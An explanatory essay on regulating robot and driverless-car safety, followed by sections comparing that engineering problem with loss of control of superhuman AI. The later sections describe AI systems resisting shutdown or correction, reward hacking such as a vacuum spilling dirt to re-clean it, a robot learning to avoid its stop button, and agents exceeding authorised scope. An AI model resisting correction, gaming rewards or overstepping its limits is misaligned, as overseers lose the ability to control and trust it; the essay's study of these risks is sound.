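A stricter standard requires the machine to match a careful and competent driver. Few of us would accept a taxi driver who was only slightly better than an average that includes drunk drivers. The British Act adopts this standard and also requires that automated vehicles make the roads safer overall. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on how to apply the Act, reports that respondents to an earlier consultation split 56% to 39% in favour. Several respondents wanted a higher standard for a machine that never gets tired. Industry replied that nobody had defined or measured a higher standard, and that setting one would delay the safety benefits.

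The government proposes to judge careful driving by behaviour, such as controlling the vehicle well, anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. The Dutch approval authority has a concrete standard for lane-keeping systems, modelled on a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

Judging a machine by watching its behaviour is practical, but it can miss faults. A driving test works for people partly because a learner who handles 40 minutes of traffic can be trusted to recognise a person pushing a bicycle, while software that drives the same route perfectly may fail to. The British government assumes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. That follows only if the tests include the rare situations in which machines make mistakes that people don't.

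Both standards can also hide a transfer of risk. In a hypothetical city, 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians die each year. Driverless cars cut occupant deaths to 20 but raise pedestrian deaths to 50. Total deaths fall by 30%, but the risk to pedestrians rises by 25%, and many of them never ride in the cars. A rule that the system must pose no unreasonable risk to any group would prevent this, or at least force the company to fix the problem before expanding.

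The hard part of such a rule is choosing the groups. Pedestrians, children and wheelchair users are obvious choices, but if the groups are small enough, some will show worse results by chance. A regulator that insisted on proof for each one would never approve anything. A more realistic approach is to look for a plausible cause of worse results, such as a perception system trained on few examples of wheelchairs, and test for it directly. The UN rules allow this, because manufacturers have to show both that the system is free from unreasonable risk and that it matches a competent and careful driver.

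### What regulators can do after release

Since 2021, NHTSA has ordered companies to report crashes that happen while an automated driving system or a Level 2 driver-assistance system is on, or within 30 seconds after it turns off. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes. They reported 927 crashes involving automated vehicles in the year before June 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

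The federal crash-reporting order doesn't require companies to publish how far their systems have driven. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained of "dangerous gaps" in the agency's data. The letter cited a Reuters investigation that found Tesla's safety claims for its Full Self-Driving system misleading. California now requires mileage figures for the vehicles it regulates, and its rules would continue to require crash reports in the state if the federal government dropped its order.

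When reports or complaints suggest a defect, NHTSA usually opens a preliminary evaluation and asks the manufacturer for data. It did so in 2025 to find out how well Tesla's Full Self-Driving responds to traffic signals, signs and lane markings (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). If the concern remains, the agency moves to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it can press for a recall. Newsday reports that a separate inquiry, into Tesla crashes in sun glare, dust and fog, has reached that stage.

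This process suits a defect like a cracked axle, because engineers can agree on what is broken and replace it. A driving error is harder to define. Waymo updated how its software responds to school buses, and NHTSA later had to ask whether the fix had worked.

California's DMV can act faster, and since April 2026 it can also impose narrower restrictions. Before then, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. In August 2023, when Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews, the department didn't want to shut the company down, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. It can now order such a cut. It can also limit where, when and in what weather a company's cars drive, or require a person in the car. Waymo's freeway ban of November 2026 is one of these restrictions.

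Targeted powers, such as barring a self-driving service from freeways, are probably an improvement because officials can use them after a near miss. An official who can only shut down the whole service will tend to wait for a disaster. But officials with targeted powers may also settle for a mild restriction when a company deserves a suspension.

An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it urgent. According to the Assembly's paper, the notice carries no set penalty. The police also don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the department may not find out if a company fails to pass one on.

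Koopman told ABC7 News, in *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*, that a fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to a big company and that what happens next is what matters. A human driver who collects enough tickets loses their licence. The nearest equivalent for a fleet would be an automatic restriction once it exceeds some number of notices per million miles, a rate the DMV could now calculate.

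Other new rules address cars that stop where they shouldn't. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Companies must now answer emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local officials can also declare an area closed, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars out of it.

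### What applies to robots and humanoids

The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, will soon be Europe's main law for robots. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly paper. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) says the EU wants it to address new risks from autonomous mobile machines and AI. Manufacturers can still assess most machines themselves, but they need an outside body when a safety function relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". Most neural networks in robots today learn before sale and never change afterwards, and it is unclear whether that phrase covers them.

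The EU's AI Act was going to add a second set of duties for AI in machinery, including risk management, documentation and human oversight. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, moving machinery to a list of products that are largely exempt from the Act's own requirements (the amending law is reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, explains that a machinery maker should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the Act. For AI in products that stay fully under the Act, such as toys, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

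*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. One rulebook is easier to follow than two, and the people who write machinery rules know more about injuries such as crushed hands. But until the Commission adds those requirements, a company that puts a general-purpose AI model into a robot has little specific law to follow. The scope of the new requirements is also unclear. Rules for AI that acts as a safety component would clearly cover a network that detects people near a robot arm, but they might not cover a planner that directs a robot to put a towel on a hot hob.

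Humanoids have no approval system of their own in Europe or the United States. In an American factory, the employer's general duty to keep the workplace safe applies to a humanoid as it does to a forklift. In an American home, the robot is a consumer product. The Consumer Product Safety Commission doesn't approve such products before sale, but manufacturers must tell it about serious hazards, and it can seek a recall. There seems to be no equivalent of NHTSA's crash-reporting order for humanoids. This is the easiest gap to close, since regulators could require reports of injuries and operating hours while there are still only thousands of humanoids.

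China has gone furthest in planning standards for humanoid robots. Early in 2026, a technical committee under its industry ministry published a framework for them, with safety and ethics as one of six parts. Such a framework mostly lists the standards that experts should write, and doesn't yet give manufacturers limits to meet or tests to pass. Many Chinese standards are voluntary even when complete.

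### Who pays, and who goes to court

After the Tempe crash, Uber settled with relatives of the woman who died, and prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

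Prosecutors in a criminal case look for a person who acted badly at a particular moment, and Vasquez was watching a television show. Many people at the company contributed, over many months, to choices such as the one-second delay before braking and the removal of a second operator. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a moral crumple zone because the nearest human absorbs the blame, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Vasquez did neglect her job, but punishing her alone gives the next company little reason to design its supervision better.

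Civil courts can divide the blame between a driver and a manufacturer. In April 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame and that he had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let Autopilot run on roads it wasn't designed for and had led drivers to trust it too much.

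In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the responsibility on the driver and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal, so the amount may not be final.

A jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, and another jury could divide the blame differently. But the case shows that a warning to stay attentive may not protect a carmaker whose design makes inattention likely. It is less relevant to robotaxis, because the jury assigned two thirds of the blame to the driver, and a robotaxi has no driver.

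British law deals with that problem by making the insurer pay the victim first when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove what went wrong in the software. Under the 2024 Act, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for most offences that arise from how the car drives itself.

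In the United States, employers usually can't be sued over injuries from workplace robots, because workers' compensation pays injured employees without proof of fault. Lawsuits therefore tend to be brought against the companies that made or installed the machine. Those companies often respond that the employer misused it, as the supplier in the Dundee engine-plant case does.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes claims against manufacturers easier. Member states must apply it to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Under both the old law and the new one, manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they weren't careless. The new directive makes clear that software is a product, including AI systems and software that a company supplies online. It doesn't cover free open-source software from outside a commercial activity.

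A manufacturer will also be liable for defects that arise after the sale if they come from an update or from the lack of a security update it should have provided. This matters for robots and cars because an ordinary software release can introduce a dangerous fault into a machine that was safe when sold.

Injured people will also find it easier to prove their case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the injury, when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Otherwise, someone burned by a home robot would have to explain the workings of a neural network that its own engineers can't fully interpret. The manufacturer can still rebut the presumption, and good logs and a sound safety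 case will make that much easier.

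## How does this engineering problem differ from the fear of losing control of superhuman AI?

The main difference is that people can still stop a dangerous robot, study what it did and change it, which they could no longer do if they lost control of a superhuman AI. Recalls, lawsuits and insurance all depend on being able to correct the machine after an accident. The two problems share some causes, so work on one can help with the other, but learning from accidents is a poor method if people may be unable to correct the system after the first serious one.

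### The long-term concern

The concern is that an AI system more capable than people will pursue a goal they did not intend and resist their attempts to correct it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the reasoning in five steps:

1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then he couldn't eat.
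2. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to keep running, gather resources and protect the goal from change, because all of these make success more likely.
3. A system that can improve itself might quickly become far more intelligent than people.
4. When people notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to shut it down or change its goal, it resists.
5. Because it is better than people at planning and persuasion, it wins.

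The argument about losing control doesn't require a conscious or malicious machine. In *AI: how can we manage robot risk?*, a 2015 World Economic Forum article, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Bernhard Petermeier wrote that people might be no more able to stop a superhuman AI than chimpanzees are to stop people.

Every step is open to dispute. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. The argument depends least on the third step, since a system that overtook people gradually could still resist them, though people would have more time to notice a bad goal. The second step is harder to dismiss because it needs only a system that plans ahead and can work out that a shutdown would interrupt its task.

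### How the two came to be contrasted

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that machines able to design better machines would leave human intelligence far behind. Early forecasts of human-level AI failed, and most researchers turned to narrow systems. According to *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018), many of them came to see talk of the distant future as a threat to the field's respectability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* revived discussion of superhuman AI in 2014.

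*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) presents the two concerns as compatible. Its short-term research topics include self-driving cars, and its long-term topics concern systems that surpass people at most mental tasks. The paper accompanied an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark acknowledged that an expert panel in 2008–09 had been sceptical about a sudden explosion of machine intelligence. But they argued that a non-negligible chance of superhuman systems is enough to justify a modest investment in long-term research, just as home insurance makes sense without a high chance of fire.

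The tone changed in 2016, when Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, called the fear of superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today" in a New York Times op-ed, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She mainly meant racism, sexism and inequality, not physical injuries. In *Nature*, Crawford and Calo argued that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use.

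Replying to Crawford in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute argued that nobody had to choose between addressing near-term problems and superintelligence (Baum, 2016). The near-term problems he listed included injuries from self-driving cars and from robots in factories and medicine. Two years later he called the two camps "presentists" and "futurists". In his account, futurists start with concern for future generations and conclude that AI could affect them most, while presentists start with current AI and then consider its effects on society. He thought it was more useful to distinguish people who build AI for its intellectual interest from people who build it to benefit society.

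In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also tried to bring the camps together, calling it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected.

### The case for treating them separately

The argument for treating the two problems separately has four premises: robot accidents happen because the robots are not competent enough, each accident harms few people, investigators can count the accidents, and the manufacturer can recall and repair the machine. If all four are true, robot safety is ordinary engineering, and preventing the loss of control of superhuman AI requires different methods and perhaps different people.

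The premise about competence fits the record well. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, quoted in Boing Boing's *AI's blind spot* (2016), wrote that the real problem with computers is that "they're too stupid". Better perception would probably have helped in both the Uber and Cruise crashes. Greater competence usually leads a robot to make fewer dangerous mistakes, but it can also let a system with the wrong goal do more damage.

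There are exceptions even among simple machines. Russell and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which it can do by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. Making it more intelligent would only help it do this faster. The injury records so far contain no clear case of this behavior, known as reward hacking.

The second premise is that each accident harms few people. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues similarly that even dire failures of narrow AI systems stay limited in scope. A robot can hit only the people within its reach, but many robots can share the same fault. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, was in all 3,067 of its cars. Suppose an update to a million home robots made one in 10,000 injure somebody each day. It would injure 100 people a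 day, or 700 if engineers took a week to trace the fault. This would be a disaster, but on a far smaller scale than human extinction.

Injuries from robots and self-driving cars are harder to count than the third premise suggests, but better injury records and published mileage would fill most of the gaps. Researchers have to rely on judgement to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and they cannot check their estimates against an observed frequency. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI leads to an outcome such as human extinction.

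The last premise, that the manufacturer can recall and repair the machine, is the weakest as stated. Waymo's fixes for school buses and closed work zones didn't end the problems. But California could still order the driverless cars off its freeways, and no car did anything to prevent it. A better premise is that people can withdraw the machine from use, whether or not they know how to repair it. The failed recalls don't contradict this premise, and the long-term concern is that it might stop being true.

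### The case for continuity

People who see one continuous problem point out that the same design mistakes occur at both scales. A misstated goal makes the vacuum cleaner spill dirt. Brookings gives the example of a program that learned to drive in circles collecting points in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent system with the goal of making paper clips takes resources from everything else and fights anyone who tries to stop it.

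Side effects and distribution shift also appear in both. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" studied them in ordinary machines such as cleaning robots. Baum's long-term example of a side effect is a superintelligence that was designed to work on the stock market but physically attacks people. Distribution shift can also involve far more than hay bales on a country road. Russell and colleagues ask whether a far more capable system would correctly apply the human concepts it had learned in radically new circumstances.

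Their two research lists share four headings for technical work. The table gives an example of each.

| Question | Robots and cars | Much more capable systems |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: does the system meet its requirements? | Proving that a car keeps a safe following distance | Proving that a system stays safe after it has modified itself many times |
| Validity: were the requirements right? | The vacuum cleaner that spills its dirt | A system that manipulates its own reward signal |
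| Security: can anyone tamper with it? | Keeping attackers out of a car's software | Containing a system that might itself attack from inside |
| Control: can people correct it later? | Handing the wheel back to a driver | Building a system that doesn't avoid shutdown |

Russell and colleagues write a typical safety proof as "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A valid proof can still fail to protect people if φ is false or ψ is the wrong requirement. The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety proof for following distance relies on an assumption that can be false, that the car ahead never brakes harder than a set limit. The vacuum cleaner was given the wrong requirement. A proof about a superhuman system could fail in either way.

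A system that rewrites itself, however, raises a problem that no robotaxi does. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a powerful formal system can't straightforwardly prove that a similar system is reliable. A self-improving system would have to establish something similar about each successor. Russell and colleagues didn't know whether anyone could get around this.

The two problems are also connected through institutions. Baum expects near-term policy to create procedures and skills that governments will need later, and notes that present AI issues have already led legal scholars to learn some of the technical details. He also thinks that a professional norm of caring about AI's effects on society would outlast any particular technology. Regulators have learned from robotaxis. California's DMV, for example, obtained more precise powers after its difficulties with Cruise. An agency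 that has never examined a safety case for a car is unlikely to examine one well for a far more capable system. But regulators can also learn bad habits, such as relying on a first crash to prompt them to act.

### When one failure may be final

Robot safety relies heavily on learning from accidents. Uber, for example, changed its braking software after the death in Tempe. Swoboda and colleagues argue that if superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence, people will probably get only one chance to respond correctly.

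Suppose a company releases ten systems in turn, and each has a 5% chance of a failure that nobody can reverse. The chance of getting through all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and engineers would learn little from each success about how to make the next system safer. If each release instead had a 5% chance of a fatal car crash, engineers would learn what to fix from each crash, so the risk could fall from one release to the next.

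Some safety methods would therefore carry over better than others. Crash statistics, recalls and compensation all depend on earlier failures, while proofs, safety cases and restrictions on where a system may operate can in principle be used before anything has failed. In practice, accidents have often exposed false assumptions in these methods, as the Nimrod fire did for that aircraft's safety case.

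Optimists reply that people would have many opportunities to intervene before a final failure. The psychologist Steven Pinker advises simply not building a doomsday computer. Blake Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips until the whole economy ran without human labour. Swoboda and colleagues accept that people have real choices before a superintelligence exists, but they doubt that later interventions would work, because a system much better than people at planning and persuasion could probably get around them.

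Their doubt follows almost directly from the definition of superintelligence. It is unclear whether weaker systems would try to resist correction and fail before any system became that capable. If they do, engineers can study those failures much as they study crashes, and the two problems are more alike than the one-chance argument suggests. Experience with robots will help much less if the first serious attempt succeeds.

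### A stop button and resistance to correction

The die-casting robot in Michigan that kept pushing against a dying man was following its program, not resisting the people who tried to free him. Distance, slow human reactions and momentum make a robot hard to stop in an emergency, and gravity adds to the problem for a humanoid. These obstacles don't grow in response to an attempt to stop the robot, whereas the fear about superhuman AI is that it would resist being shut down.

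A system that chooses its own actions to complete a task might resist being switched off. Russell and colleagues explain that avoiding deactivation is a natural subgoal for such a system, because it can't finish the task once it is off. Researchers call a system without this tendency *corrigible*. The tendency may not require much intelligence. Suppose a company trains a delivery robot to complete as many deliveries as possible, and one warehouse worker often presses its stop button. Routes that avoid this worker score higher, so training could favour them, even though the robot doesn't understand what the button is for.

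*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses the problem as a game between a human, who can press a robot's off switch, and the robot, which can disable the switch. Its proposed solution is to make the robot uncertain about what the human wants. As an invented example, suppose the robot has a plan that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to the human and a 40% chance of costing the human 10. It has three options:

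- If it disables the switch and acts, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points.
- If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
- If it leaves the switch alone, a rational human lets a good plan continue and stops a bad one, so it expects 0.6 × 10 = 6 points.

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because the human's decision tells it something about its own plan. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, the expected score is

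0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10 × ε = 6 − 10ε

This is still better than 2 points as long as the human is wrong less than 40% of the time.

Now suppose the robot is certain that its plan is worth 2 points. Disabling the switch gives 2 points, and leaving it alone gives 2 × (1 − ε), which is lower if there is any chance ε of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a similar result: if the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

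This principle is useful for designers, but it depends on the robot trying to give the human what they want and being unsure only about what that is. A system that is confidently wrong has no such reason to accept correction. This matters for machine learning systems, which tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

A simpler solution for today's robots is to put the stop button on a separate circuit that the robot's software can't change. That should remain the rule when a general-purpose model controls the robot, however well the model behaves in tests. A separate circuit would protect people less from a system that could copy itself to other computers or persuade the operator not to press the button.

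### What "near" and "long" mix together

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the two labels combine several questions that have separate answers. They identify four dimensions:

- *Capabilities*: does the problem come from present AI or from much more advanced AI?
- *Impacts*: do the effects come soon or far in the future?
- *Certainty*: how well do researchers understand the problem?
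- *Extremity*: how large could the harm be?

Each dimension is a spectrum. Prunkl and Whittlestone don't rate individual machines, so the ratings in the table are only a rough application of their idea.

| | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | Present, often a fixed program | Immediate | High, after decades of accidents | Usually one person |
| Robotaxi fleet | Present, largely learned | Immediate, with slower effects on law and streets | Good for Waymo's injury rate, poor for deaths | A few people per crash, but a fault can affect thousands of cars |
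| Home robot with a general-purpose model | Present and changing quickly | Mostly in the next few years | Low, with little testing around real people | A household, or many if a fault is in every robot |
| Superhuman system | Far beyond today's robots | Unknown date, possibly permanent effects | Very low | Up to human extinction |

The factory arm and the superhuman system are at opposite ends of every column, which is why the two-way split seems natural. The home robot doesn't fit this split, because people can already buy or test one, but its dangers are almost as poorly measured as those of machines that don't exist yet. Prunkl and Whittlestone warn that a two-way split can lead researchers to neglect such in-between cases.

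Prunkl and Whittlestone also show how the labels cause people to talk past each other. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that experts didn't expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on it arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the real disagreement was over whether work on the problem today is important and likely to succeed. Others disagree about values, such as whether people alive now have a stronger claim to help than people who will live later.

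The difference in timing has also become less clear, because loss of control is no longer only a distant concern. In 2026, AI agents acted outside their authorised scope on real computer systems, as OpenAI described in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Exceeding an authorised scope is still a far less extreme failure than lasting resistance to correction.

### Does one concern crowd out the other?

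In 2023, a *Nature* editorial repeated Crawford's charge of distraction, urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, which examines the editorial, notes that the question had by then reached the White House and Downing Street. The charge could mean that the public worries less about present harms, that politicians neglect them, or that money goes elsewhere, and the evidence differs for each of these claims.

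The best evidence is about public opinion and comes from three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi ran in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second study, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline statistically significant result, but the larger third study found no such effect.

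This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, though reading five headlines once is very different from years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the charge in politics. In 2024, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, so the paper is not from a neutral source. One governor's decisions are also weak evidence about politics in general, although anyone can check them.

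The evidence on funding is the weakest. Swoboda and colleagues cite an analysis in which organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding after interest in existential risk rose, but they might have received more without that interest. Research output gives a rough indication of whether one field has displaced the other. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by their keywords and found 2,874 on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 that combined the two. Neither field has displaced the other at these conferences, but 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same field.

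The definition of "AI safety" could still affect who gets money and influence. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that if the term comes to mean only future catastrophes, funders will automatically give work on present harms a lower priority, and governments will leave experts on those harms out of their discussions. Excluding robot injuries would be odd, since engineers used the word "safety" for them long before anyone applied it to superintelligence.

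Brookings recommends the opposite priority, with most time and money going to urgent risks. One of its reasons was that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research, but that judgement was about the systems of mid-2025 and looks out of date. Its other reason, that work on misalignment in today's systems may provide clues for dealing with later ones, is stronger.

None of these studies measured robot injuries. The present harms discussed in the debate are mostly bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Factory inspection and superintelligence research probably seldom compete for money. They are more likely to compete for engineers who understand neural networks and for legislators' time.

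The two camps can support the same rule without settling their dispute. *Bridging the gap* proposes an "incompletely theorised agreement", a legal idea in which people agree on a policy but not on the reasons for it. One such policy could be a requirement that every home robot have a stop circuit its AI model can't alter. One camp might support it to prevent injuries such as burned hands, and the other because of what later models might do.
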